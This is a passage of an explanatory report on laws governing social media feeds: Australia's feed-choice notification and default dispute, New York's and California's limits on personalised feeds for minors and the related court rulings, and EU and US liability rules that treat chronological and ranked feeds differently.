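Journalists at the September launch asked whether Australia would avoid Europe's experience of "malicious compliance", in which companies obey the letter of a law while making the result unpleasant. Wells replied that the government could make rules about the tools, and that a notification asking people to choose their main feed would work differently from the European settings. Users would also be able to change their choice as often as they wished. When asked about stripped-down versions, she referred to the draft law and didn't identify a safeguard. The rules could fairly easily include one by requiring messaging, posting and search to work the same way whichever feed a person chooses.

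The maximum penalty for breaching the duty of care is A$109.2 million or 5% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. GeekRadar calculates that the 5% figure is greater once turnover passes A$2.184 billion. A company with A$4 billion in turnover, for example, could face a penalty of up to A$200 million. A court decides the actual amount.

The government's September draft had only the fixed sum. The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, pushed for the percentage, which could mean fines of about $10 billion for Meta, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026). The amendment made fines a serious cost for large companies, which could have tolerated the fixed sum. It will affect feeds only if the rules are specific enough for a regulator to prove a breach.

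### The dispute over the default

The Australian campaign behind the plan asked for recommendation algorithms to be off until a user turned them on, which goes further than a notification. Teach Us Consent, an advocacy group founded by Chanel Contos, launched the campaign, Fix Our Feeds, with an open letter to Albanese in December 2025. The independent members of parliament also asked for this default in their letter to Wells. More than 15,000 Australians pledged support, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). SBS's *Should adults opt in to switch off their social media algorithm* reported that two former prime ministers, Julia Gillard and Malcolm Turnbull, also backed the campaign.

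The Greens took up the idea in their own bill, introduced on 1 April 2026, which would have forced companies to make algorithmic feeds "an opt-in user choice", according to The Greens' *Greens to take on big tech as Government’s social media ban fails* (2026). Under this model, a platform would need a user's explicit consent before showing them algorithmic content, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*.

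The term "opt in" is confusing in this dispute because it can refer to either feed. The campaign uses it to mean that people opt in to recommendations. SBS described an "opt-in feature" for switching algorithms on and off, which could mean they are on by default. In the government's announcement, users opt in to one feed and opt out of the other, which leaves the starting feed unstated. A clearer question is what people see if they never change a setting.

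The government chose the notification over a follow-only default. Asked why, Wells called the notification "optimal through the middle" and "a neutral choice". She also expected many people to pick the algorithm because they find it entertaining or use it to discover small businesses in their suburb, which is a reasonable argument against making the decision for them.

A notification is neutral only for people who answer it, which weakens the argument. The September announcement doesn't specify which feed appears after someone dismisses the message. This could matter more than how many people choose the follow-only feed. Suppose that out of 100 users, 15 choose the follow-only feed, 45 choose recommendations and 40 dismiss the message. If the app keeps showing recommendations to those 40, 15 people have a follow-only default. If it treats dismissing the message as refusing recommendations,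 55 do.

A rule could avoid this by requiring an answer before the feed loads. That would annoy people who only wanted to check a message, and some of them would press whichever button was nearest, so the rule would have to specify which button comes first or require platforms to vary the order at random. It would also have to control the wording, because platforms could describe the same feed as "Keep my personalised experience" or "Let the app choose posts for me".

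Channel 4 News reports that the Teach Us Consent campaign considers the notification consistent with its opt-in approach. That is true if recommendations stay off until the user agrees to them. If the ranked feed keeps running after a user dismisses the notification, that user still has the arrangement the campaign set out to replace.

Teach Us Consent has since taken its campaign to the United Kingdom. It commissioned a survey of 1,966 British adults, in which 90% said they worried about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health. People can have that worry and still want recommendations for themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how many would choose a follow-only feed. The British government responded by pointing to its planned social media ban for under-16s.

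The Greens kept pressing for a stronger law after the September draft. Their communications spokesperson, Sarah Hanson-Young, wanted companies to drop the "endless doomscroll" and promised amendments. In the final deal, the party also won penalties for companies that fail to protect users from addictive algorithms, but not a follow-only default.

### The free-speech objection

The opposition Coalition objected that the bill went too far. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party argued that the draft did too little to protect free speech and journalism and gave the minister too much power. Sarah Henderson, the shadow communications minister, criticised its "unfettered powers to make regulations". Pauline Hanson, the leader of the One Nation party, accused the government of trying to censor political speech.

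Most of this criticism concerned the bill's provisions on harmful content. The September draft would have let the minister add categories of harm. Labor removed that power in October, so that only parliament could extend the list, according to The Queenslander's *Algorithm changes set to pass after Labor backdown* (2026). The Coalition still voted against the bill in November, and wanted the government to use existing laws against harmful content instead.

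The free-speech argument is much weaker as an objection to giving users a choice of feed. A follow-only feed removes no posts and doesn't require anyone to judge their content, and users can return to recommendations at any time. Speakers lose some reach when people choose this feed, but only among those who have decided not to hear from strangers.

The complaint about ministerial power is stronger here, because the October concession covered categories of content and left the minister's power over feed tools in place. A future minister could presumably rewrite the rules on which services must comply and what their controls look like. But Wells says the Senate could disallow rules made by her or a successor, as it can with other rules under the Online Safety Act. Defining the alternative feed in the act would have given users and companies more certainty, but the government would have had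 to return to parliament whenever an app's design changed.

### How much a default changes

The Australian dispute depends on how much the default feed affects which feed people end up using. Research on other decisions suggests that defaults often matter a great deal. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies and found that defaults shifted choices by an average of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. The results varied widely, and defaults had more influence when people took them as a recommendation.

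Two studies compared defaults with a prompted choice like Australia's. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to become donors, compared with 82% who stayed donors when that was the default and 79% who agreed when they had to choose without a default. It seems most people were willing to donate but wouldn't make the effort to say so.

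The other study, *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009), examined an American company that had required new employees to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join its pension plan. The company later dropped this requirement and enrolled only those who asked. Three months after being hired, 69% of the employees who had to decide had joined, compared with 41% of those hired after the change.

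Carroll and colleagues also worked out that a required decision works better than a default when people's preferences differ a lot and they tend to put the decision off. That describes social media feeds quite well and supports Wells's position. But Carroll and colleagues found that a default works better when people don't understand the options, and someone who has spent ten years on ranked feeds may have little idea what a follow-only feed would be like.

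People rarely make decisions about organ donation or pensions. Internet search is a closer comparison because people use it daily and can see the results at once. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran an experiment with American users of Google. Asking them to choose a search engine raised the market share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, 33% of them preferred to keep it. The researchers also changed some users' default to Bing, and many didn't switch back, which the paper attributes to inattention.

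If feeds work like search engines, Australia's notification will lead few people to switch feeds, and a follow-only default would move many more. Some would stay with the follow-only feed because they had come to like it, and others because they never got round to changing it. The experiment also suggests an option that neither side in Australia proposed. A platform could show every user the follow-only feed for two weeks, then ask which feed they want once they had tried both.

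The comparison is limited because Google and Bing do much the same job, whereas a follow-only feed and TikTok's For You feed show different material. People may therefore have stronger preferences between the feeds, which could favour either one.

### What take-up figures can show

There is little direct evidence on feeds, mainly because the companies hold the figures and seldom publish them. Platformer's observation that most people avoid chronological feeds probably describes use correctly. It is weaker evidence of what people want, because almost every such feed has been an option that users had to find and, in many cases, select again at each visit.

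Resets alone can make a follow-only feed look less popular than it is. Suppose 10% of users want a follow-only feed, but the app returns to recommendations every time it opens. If those users switch back on one visit in five, the follow-only feed accounts for 2% of visits. A company could truthfully report that figure, and readers would underestimate demand by a factor of five.

The Amsterdam order created an opportunity to measure this. If Meta preserved the choice for Dutch users and kept resetting it elsewhere, comparing use in the Netherlands and, say, Belgium before and after the change would show how much the resets had reduced it. Meta has the data for this comparison, which the Commission has the power to request.

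Australia could collect better figures from the start if the minister's rules required platforms to report them. The most useful figures would show how many people chose a feed, how many dismissed the notification, and how many still used each feed after a month and after a year. Platforms should also report how many of their users follow fewer than, say, 20 accounts. Someone who tries a follow-only feed, finds three posts in it and goes back to recommendations has left because the feed had too few posts, not because they dislike time order or prefer strangers' posts to their friends'.

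## Laws that restrict personalised feeds for minors

Several US states have gone further than requiring platforms to offer a choice of feed, but only for minors. In 2024, New York and California each adopted a law that bars platforms from showing a minor a personalised feed without a parent's consent. Minors can still use the platform, and adults can keep their personalised feeds once the platform has established that they are adults. Both laws restrict the data used to build a feed but, like Article 38 in Europe, do not specify its order. Officials and journalists nevertheless often describe the result as a chronological feed.

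### What New York counts as an "addictive feed"

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in June 2024, but it could not take effect until the state's attorney general, Letitia James, had written detailed rules. James released them on 28 July 2026, and the act takes effect on 25 January 2027.

The New York State Senate bill *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023) defines a feed as addictive if the platform recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts based at least "in part" on information associated with the viewer or the viewer's device.

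The definition of an "addictive" feed doesn't depend on engagement or whether anyone becomes addicted. It would cover a feed that used a teenager's history to find calmer videos, but not an endless list of the most shared prank videos in the state.

The act then lists eight things a feed may rely on, alone or in combination, without becoming addictive.

| What the feed may rely on | Example |
|---|---|
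| Information the platform doesn't keep tied to the user, if it doesn't concern the user's past interactions with posts | Probably the phone's rough location at that moment |
| Privacy and accessibility settings, and technical information about the device | Choosing videos with captions for a user who has turned captions on |
| A request for a specific post, or a subscription to an account, page or group | Posts from a friend or a football club's group |
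| A request to block, raise or lower such posts | Keeping a sister's posts at the top |
| Private messages | A chat between two friends |
| A specific search | Results for "long division" |
| The next item in an existing sequence from one source | Part two of a tutorial |
| Whatever the act itself requires | Knowing that the user is under 18 |

The exclusion for subscriptions permits a chronological feed of followed accounts. It applies only if the platform doesn't use other information about the user to choose among those posts. X's Following tab sorted by "Most recent" would therefore qualify, but the tab's default setting would not if Grok ranks the posts by the user's history. The exclusion also covers groups, so New York's law allows posts from strangers in a group the user joined, however large the group is.

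The final rules reword the definition. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, they cover feeds based on information "persistently associated" with the user or device, or on the user's previous interactions with other people's posts. Those include interactions on other platforms, so the rules also cover a feed based on a teenager's viewing history bought from another company.

### Would a popularity chart comply?

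If a platform showed every minor in New York the same chart of the week's most liked posts, the chart would not be an addictive feed on the wording of the definition because, as under Article 38, a total of everyone's likes is not information about one viewer. A court is unlikely to accept the objection that the chart is personalised because the total includes the viewer's own likes and "in part" has no minimum. A feed of followed accounts with the most liked posts first would fall outside the definition for the same reason.

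Popularity charts for narrower groups are harder to classify. A chart of what is popular among 14-year-olds, shown only to 14-year-olds, uses the viewer's age, and New York's exclusions seem to allow platforms to use age only as far as compliance requires. The classification of a town's chart might depend on whether the platform checks the phone's location each time or stores a home town in the user's profile.

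The state's announcement describes a narrower result. According to News Photos Features' *NYS Governor Hochul, AG James Announce Safe for Kids Act Rules*, which reprints it, users under 18 will see only posts from accounts they follow or otherwise select, in "a set sequence, such as chronological order". Neither of these limits, on the source of posts or on their order, is in the definition, so the chart of strangers' popular posts would fit the act but not the announcement.

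Even the phrase "set sequence" doesn't clearly require chronological order. Sorting by total likes also follows a fixed rule, and the words "such as" make chronological order only an example. The act's statement of intent also gives feeds "listed in chronological order" as one kind of content minors can still view.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026) nevertheless presents the set sequence as a requirement. A court would start from the act and the rules, and would probably give a press release little weight. But a company that built a popularity chart for minors would rely on a reading of the law that the office enforcing it has not publicly adopted.

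### The 20% threshold

The act applies only where an addictive feed is a significant part of the service, which the rules define as at least 20% of the time that monthly active users spend on the platform over any six-month period. If users spend 100 million hours on a messaging app in six months and 15 million of those hours on its personalised video tab, the act does not apply and the app can show the tab to children. The act would apply if they spent 20 million of those hours on the tab.

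According to Inside Privacy's summary, this measure covers users of all ages. An app where adults mostly chat and teenagers mostly watch videos could therefore stay below 20% even if its young users spend most of their time in the personalised tab.

NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, a statement by a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objects that no platform can measure this figure in advance. The objection is weak for the largest companies, which track viewing time closely and are far from the 20% threshold. It is stronger for a small service that might cross the threshold because one feature suddenly became popular, or that isn't sure which of its screens count as addictive feeds.

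### Consent, equal service and penalties

A minor who wants a personalised feed must ask for it and agree to the platform contacting a parent. According to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), another law firm's summary, the platform must then tell the parent that the child can use the service without the addictive feed. The parent must pass an age check, and either the parent or the minor can withdraw consent later.

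If the parent refuses, New York's act bars the platform from shutting the child out, withholding or degrading any feature, or charging more for it because the platform can't show the child an addictive feed. Australian journalists raised this kind of penalty when they asked about European users who lost instant messaging after turning off the algorithm. Lawmakers could easily copy New York's clause into a law for adults.

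The act also bans platforms from sending minors notifications about an addictive feed between midnight and 6 a.m. without parental consent. It protects good-faith removal of obscene, violent or harassing material, so platforms can keep their safety filters in minors' feeds.

Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and can seek up to $5,000 per violation as well as other remedies. The New York State Senate's text doesn't define a violation. If each affected child counted as one violation, a platform that wrongly showed personalised feeds to 100,000 minors could face penalties of up to $500 million. The text bars any suit until 180 days after the act takes effect, so the first case could come in late July 2027 at the earliest.

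### California's two laws

California's Senate Bill 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, works in much the same way. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, the federal trial judge Edward Davila (2026) explains that the law defines an addictive feed as one that selects or prioritises users' posts using information the user provided, or other information associated with the user or device. The exclusions resemble New York's and cover searches, private messages and accounts the user has expressly asked to see. One exclusion is stricter, covering the next video from the same creator only if it doesn't play automatically.

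A popularity chart would comply in California for the same reason as in New York. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) quoted the California attorney general's explanation that, with some exceptions, platforms can't use information provided by minors to decide what to show them. This supports reading the law as a limit on data. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs California bill to limit ‘addictive’ social media feeds for kids* nevertheless reported that the bill would "effectively require" posts from people children follow to appear in chronological order. Some platforms may well comply that way, as Meta did in Europe, but the law doesn't require it.

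SB 976 also requires platforms to give parents two controls. One limits a child's time on an addictive feed to an hour a day unless the parent changes the limit. The other sets the child's default feed to one that uses no information about the child except age or status as a minor.

Read literally, the clause on the default feed rules out even a follow-only feed, because a list of followed accounts is information the user provided. That would leave the child with something like a popularity chart or a stream of everyone's newest posts. A court would probably read the clause together with the exclusion for accounts the user has asked to see, but drafters who want a follow-only default should state this expressly. YouTube has challenged the default provisions as unconstitutionally vague.

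California went further for younger children on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 child-safety bills. *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bills ban autoplay and feeds ranked on a minor's own history and profile for users under 16. It describes the ban as mandatory, so a parent could apparently not consent to a personalised feed for a 15-year-old, but could for a 16-year-old under SB 976. This ban also concerns the use of a minor's data, so as described it would permit a popularity chart.

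### Nebraska's chronological option

Nebraska's law reportedly requires a chronological option, which would make it closer to a rule about the order of posts than anything in New York or California. Those two states appear to allow a popularity chart, which would not meet Nebraska's requirement on its own. A chronological requirement would still govern only the order of posts, unless the law also specifies where the posts come from, whether any can be left out, and which feed is the default.

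### Why these laws need age checks

A platform can't treat minors differently without knowing which users are minors. In New York, a platform may not show anyone an addictive feed until it has used an approved method to determine that the person isn't a minor, or has a parent's consent, so an adult who ignores the check gets the same feed as a child.

The rules allow three kinds of age check. Age estimation uses a physical or behavioural trait, for example from a selfie or a voice recording. Age inference uses other verified information, such as an email address, a phone number or the user's activity on the platform. Age verification relies on an identity document or an official record. A platform must offer at least one method that doesn't require government identification.

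Each age-check method must meet limits on how often it mistakes a minor for an adult. According to ZwillGen, the limit is 1% for children aged 8 to 13 and rises to 15% for 17-year-olds, who are hard to distinguish from 18-year-olds. An accredited outside tester must certify each method every year and check how easily users can cheat it. Companies must keep the test results for at least 10 years, although the state's announcement gives the figure as five.

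Age checks could misclassify more adults than minors because there are more adults. Suppose 95,000 adults and 5,000 minors use a platform in New York. If the check wrongly classes 3% of the adults as minors, 2,850 adults lose their personalised feeds until they appeal. Even if it misses 15% of the minors, only 750 get a feed they shouldn't have.

NetChoice argues that every user will have to hand over sensitive information, which creates a target for hackers. The American Civil Liberties Union of California raised a similar concern about SB 976. New York's rules partly address this concern by requiring companies to collect as little data as possible and to delete or de-identify it immediately after use. But companies must also keep a record of each user's age status, and of how and when they established it, for at least five years. Inferring age from activity on the platform requires the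 least from users, but it involves profiling them before the platform knows whether it is allowed to.

California is moving towards the same arrangement. Until the end of 2026, SB 976 applies only to users whom a platform actually knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, a platform must treat every user as a minor unless it has "reasonably determined" otherwise. Regulations explaining how to make that determination are due by the same day. The California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) still lists them as under review, and another state office then has 30 working days to check them. Unless that office receives the final text by mid-November, a full review would run past the deadline.

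### The free-speech question

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how governments can restrict speech. It protects a newspaper's choice of which articles to print and people's right to receive what others publish. The platforms argue that choosing posts for a user is a similar editorial choice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that teenagers have a right to receive recommendations. California replies that it is regulating "addictive design features", as its attorney general put it in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025).

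How a court reviews these laws depends largely on whether a personalised feed counts as the platform's speech. If it doesn't, restricting the feed doesn't burden the platform's own speech. If it does, a law that depends on the content of the speech faces strict scrutiny, which means the state must use the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Other laws face intermediate scrutiny, under which the state needs an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires.

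The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2024. It concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own content standards to a feed. But it sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered the full range of services the laws covered. It also didn't decide whether a platform expresses itself through feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

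Both sides can also draw on the justices' separate opinions. Amy Coney Barrett suggested that automated tools might weaken the link between a feed and any human judgment. Samuel Alito thought a collection of other people's speech is protected only if the collection is itself expressive, and gave chronological order as an example of an arrangement that is not expressive.

### The Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling

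NetChoice sued to block California's SB 976 in 2024. District judge Edward Davila blocked a reporting duty and the limits on notifications but let the feed restrictions stand. NetChoice appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which largely upheld his ruling on 9 September 2025.

NetChoice had brought two kinds of challenge, one of them a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its uses. To win a facial challenge on free-speech grounds, the challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Nelson, writing for the three judges, accepted that some personalised feeds may be expressive, but found that NetChoice hadn't shown how many were or how the law would affect the rest.

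An as-applied challenge contests a law only as it applies to a particular company. The judges described a range from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' preferences back to them. A court would have to see how each company's algorithm worked to place its feed on that range, so NetChoice couldn't bring the claim on its members' behalf.

Among the law's other rules, the court blocked one that hid like counts from minors by default, because it depended on content and California had less restrictive ways to protect children's mental health. It upheld a rule that made minors' accounts private by default, which didn't depend on content and survived intermediate scrutiny. It declined to rule on age checks because they hadn't started.

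### Davila's "mirror"

After that ruling, Meta, TikTok and Google, with its subsidiary YouTube, sued separately and described their own systems. In a preliminary decision on 5 August 2026, Davila refused to block the feed restrictions because he found that the companies were unlikely to win.

Each company had told Davila what message its feed conveyed. TikTok said the message was that the videos fit its values and that the user would find them informative or entertaining. YouTube said it was that the user would find the videos interesting and enriching, and Meta said it was that its services reflected the user's interests. Davila summarised all three as roughly "we think you will find this content interesting". In his view, the companies never made that judgment, because they left it to software that predicts engagement from a user's history without understanding the content. He called the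 feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

The companies replied that people design and supervise these systems and had chosen engagement as the goal. Davila was not persuaded by this argument or by the comparison with content moderation, which he agreed can be expressive. He gave the example of a platform that bans self-harm content because of a value judgment, but shows cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

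The mirror comparison fits a ranking system's predictions about the user better than it fits the whole system. The company chooses the weights in a formula like X's and the quality scores that most platforms add, so a feed combines those predictions with the company's own standards. A newspaper editor who picks stories by their likely sales is also predicting what readers want, and the First Amendment still protects the newspaper.

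California's SB 976 leaves a platform free to apply its own standards as long as it applies them to every minor alike. The platform can demote spam, promote posts it considers informative, or have its staff choose the day's best videos, but it can't tailor the result to one child. The burden on its expression is therefore fairly small, even if some of the feed is expressive. This is a better argument for California than comparing the feed to a mirror. The clearest loss is the message that a particular post would suit a particular person, which a librarian conveys by recommending a book.

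Clay Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, saw the ruling as harmful to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* had assumed that if a platform's own contribution to a feed lost Section 230's protection from liability, it would be protected as speech, but noted that Davila's order puts this in doubt.

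### What teenagers would lose

*California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) summarises a brief that the EFF filed with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The groups argue that SB 976 keeps young people from using the internet to its full potential. The posts in a feed are other users' speech, and the law makes a teenager get a parent's permission before a platform may recommend those posts. The EFF's argument therefore doesn't depend on whether the platform is speaking.

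The states can reply that no post becomes unavailable, since minors can still search for anything, follow anyone, and open any public post that a friend sends them. This answer works well for teenagers who know what to look for, but less well for those who don't yet know that a community or an idea exists. A popularity chart would be slow to show it to them.

Parental consent requirements make personalised feeds harder to get for some children than for others. Groups that advocate for LGBTQ+ youth told California's legislature that the bill could cut young people off from emotional support, particularly in places hostile to them. A teenager in such a place may not want to ask a parent to approve personalised recommendations. Under New York's rules, a teenager who asks for them also agrees to let the platform contact the parent.

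### A chronological mandate would be harder to defend

The reasoning that protects SB 976 offers weaker support for a law that requires chronological feeds. Davila quoted Alito's view that arranging posts chronologically isn't expressive, so a platform would struggle to argue that such a feed forces a message on it. It would have a stronger objection that the law bars it from showing every teenager ten posts chosen by its staff, which SB 976 allows. That selection is much closer to a newspaper's front page than a prediction about one user is.

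A law that only required platforms to offer a chronological option would be easier to defend, since a platform could keep showing its own selection to everyone who hadn't switched. A chronological default falls somewhere between an option and a mandatory chronological feed. The courts in these cases did not have to decide either question, because neither New York nor California requires time order.

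### The appeal in Meta v. Bonta

The companies appealed and asked Davila to block the law in the meantime. Meta told him that the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Davila refused again later in August. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported that he found the companies had not shown that complying during the appeal would cause them irreparable harm.

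In September the three companies urged the Ninth Circuit to stop enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). The EFF filed its brief a few days later. California responded in October by asking the court to uphold the restrictions, according to MediaPost's *California To Court*.

California could still win if the Ninth Circuit rejects the mirror comparison. Davila concluded in his first ruling that the definition of an addictive feed doesn't depend on content, so the law might face only intermediate scrutiny, which the private-account rule survived. The state would then have to show that limiting personalisation protects children. The industry has argued that it is wrong to assume algorithmic feeds are harmful and chronological ones safe.

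Courts in New York may have to decide the same dispute separately for that state's act, because the Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind them. NetChoice calls the New York rules unconstitutional and cites the injunctions it has won against similar laws in California and Arkansas. The remaining California injunction covers like counts, notifications and a reporting duty, but leaves the restrictions on personalised feeds in force.

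## Liability rules that treat chronological feeds differently

A law can favour chronological feeds without requiring them. If people can sue a platform over the posts it ranks but not over those it lists by time, the company has a financial reason to choose time order, and no inspector has to check the feed. Haugen preferred a version of this approach when she asked the Senate to change Section 230. European courts moved toward it in 2026 without new legislation, and members of the US Congress have proposed it in several bills.

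### Hosting protection and the *Coyote* ruling

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act shields a service that stores information for its users from liability for illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and removes it quickly once it does. This is called hosting protection. If someone posts a false accusation about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour normally can't claim damages from Meta for the hours before anyone reported the post. If Meta ignores the report, it loses its protection for that post.

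The rule comes from the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, and courts have long limited it to services that play a neutral role. On 16 June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained when an algorithm ends that neutrality. Coyote System, a French company, runs an app in which drivers warn each other about hazards and police checks. It challenged a French ban on relaying warnings about certain roadside checks, arguing in part that it merely hosted what drivers wrote. The case was decided as *WebGroup Czech Republic and Coyote System*, together with a challenge by pornography sites to age checks.

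To keep its liability protection, a host must have neither knowledge of the information nor control over it, according to the CJEU press release *Information society services* (2026). A provider has control if it uses an algorithm to determine whether, how, under what conditions and "in which order of priority" it passes the information on. *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, an analysis by the law firm Matheson, explains that knowledge and control are separate grounds for losing that protection. A platform can therefore lose it for a post that none of its staff has seen.

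A chronological feed probably falls outside this test, though national courts have to judge each service by how it works. Read literally, the test would cover such a feed, because sorting by timestamp is an algorithm and "newest first" is an order of priority. But the judgment contains two limits that the press release leaves out. According to De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, the algorithm must go beyond mere categorisation or indexing, and it must make these choices in the interest of the provider or its service. Sorting by time is much like indexing, and a provider can't tune a timestamp to keep people scrolling.

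Some ranked feeds may also count as neutral. Matheson points out that the Court cited, and did not overturn, an earlier decision that treated a video platform as neutral even though it recommended videos based on users' preferences. A feed like X's For You seems unlikely to qualify, since X sets the ranking weights itself and changes them when it likes.

A platform that loses hosting protection is liable only if the person suing proves fault, causation and whatever else national law requires. But the platform also loses the benefit of the EU's ban on laws that oblige hosts to monitor everything their users post. A court can still order a platform that keeps the protection to take down a particular post.

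A month later, in *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, the Court applied the knowledge ground to YouTube. Google had examined the main themes and most-viewed videos of creators' channels before agreeing to share advertising revenue with the creators. The Court held that Google therefore knew essentially what the channels contained and couldn't claim protection for them. A platform that sorted every post by time could lose protection in the same way if it vetted creators before paying them.

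The *Coyote* ruling interprets the older directive, but the Digital Services Act kept the relevant wording. FitzGerald (2026) argued in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* that the Court had gutted Europe's equivalent of Section 230 without a proper explanation.

### The Frankfurt judgment against Meta

The Frankfurt Regional Court applied the test to a large social network on 16 September 2026. Fraudsters set up fake profiles and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram using the logo of Finanzfluss, a German financial education company, and the face of its co-founder, Thomas Kehl. People who clicked ended up in closed WhatsApp groups that promoted fraudulent investments. Finanzfluss reported more than 250 fakes in one month (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026, *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption*). Meta removed them, sometimes after weeks, while new ones appeared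 almost daily. Finanzfluss had to assign a full-time employee to the problem.

The judges rejected Meta's claim to be a neutral host, because its advertising auction and feed algorithms gave it control over what people saw. They ordered Meta to stop distributing the fakes, disclose how many views each had received and how much revenue it had brought in, and compensate both claimants. Each future violation can cost Meta up to €250,000, according to Rijo's *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (2026). The order covers only fakes like the examples in the court file, since the judges dismissed the broader requests as too vague. The judgment is not final, and ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* (2026) reported that Meta was considering legal steps.

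The judges explained that the ruling wouldn't strip every social network of liability protection, because purely chronological feeds would probably keep it, as would traditional online forums. Penfrat (2026), who follows EU digital policy, believed this was the first ruling to name Mastodon and Bluesky as networks better shielded from liability.

The judges overlooked Bluesky's Discover feed, as Hof noted, and treated the service's time order as *gerichtsbekannt*, a fact already known to the court. The mistake doesn't affect the result against Meta, but it leaves unclear whether a platform with both ranked and chronological feeds loses protection for the whole service or only for the ranked ones. This matters for nearly every large platform, including Facebook, Instagram and X, which all have both. A platform gains nothing by adding a chronological tab if one ranked tab removes protection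 from the whole service. If courts decide feed by feed, however, every user who switches to time order reduces the company's legal exposure, which gives the company a reason to make switching easy.

The court's remark is also limited to user feeds. The fraudsters used paid advertisements as well as ordinary posts, and the judges based their finding that Meta had control partly on its ad auction. A platform that listed posts by time but still auctioned the ad slots between them would probably still risk liability for the ads.

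The Court of Justice may soon have to return to the subject. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred to it a long dispute between Meta and the Green politician Renate Künast, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*. The case began with a false quotation attributed to Künast on Facebook. *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) reported that the case could have far-reaching consequences for the company.

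### Section 230 and recommendations

Section 230, which the US Congress passed in 1996, protects platforms more strongly than the European rule. A platform may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This protection doesn't depend on what the platform knows, so a platform usually remains protected even if it ignores a report. Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property. The section doesn't mention ranking, and American appeals courts disagree on whether it covers recommendations.

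In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks, and their families, argued that Facebook's algorithms had shown Hamas's posts to the people most likely to welcome them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled for Facebook by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided where to place material and whom to show it to, and that using an algorithm to do so doesn't make Facebook the author. The dissenting judge, Robert Katzmann, thought that by suggesting friends and groups, Facebook was sending users a message of its own. Under the majority's view, a ranked feed gets the same legal protection as a chronological one.

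*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's For You feed showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, allowed part of her mother's lawsuit to proceed. Drawing on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided weeks earlier, it reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, it is also the platform's speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. The judges added that they might have ruled differently if Anderson had found the video by searching. By that logic, a chronological feed of followed accounts should keep its protection because the user chose those accounts, but the court didn't have to decide this.

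An obvious difficulty with the reasoning in *Anderson* is that books are still their authors' speech, even though a bookshop's choice of stock may be expressive. Congress also wrote Section 230 partly in response to a 1995 ruling that had exposed an online service to liability because it moderated its message boards, so the law was meant to protect at least some editorial choices. Defenders of *Anderson* can reply that Congress wasn't thinking in 1996 about platforms that push dangerous videos to children who never looked for them.

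The Supreme Court left the question open in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), which it resolved without interpreting Section 230. The Fourth Circuit sided with the *Force* majority in 2025. Arguments that help platforms under the First Amendment can hurt them under Section 230. In California, platforms told Judge Davila that their feeds are their own speech, which is close to the premise on which TikTok lost its protection in *Anderson*. His finding that a feed is a mirror hurts them under the First Amendment but might help them under Section 230.

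### Bills that exempt chronological feeds

Several bills would have Congress answer the question directly, by removing protection for some kinds of feed and keeping it for others.

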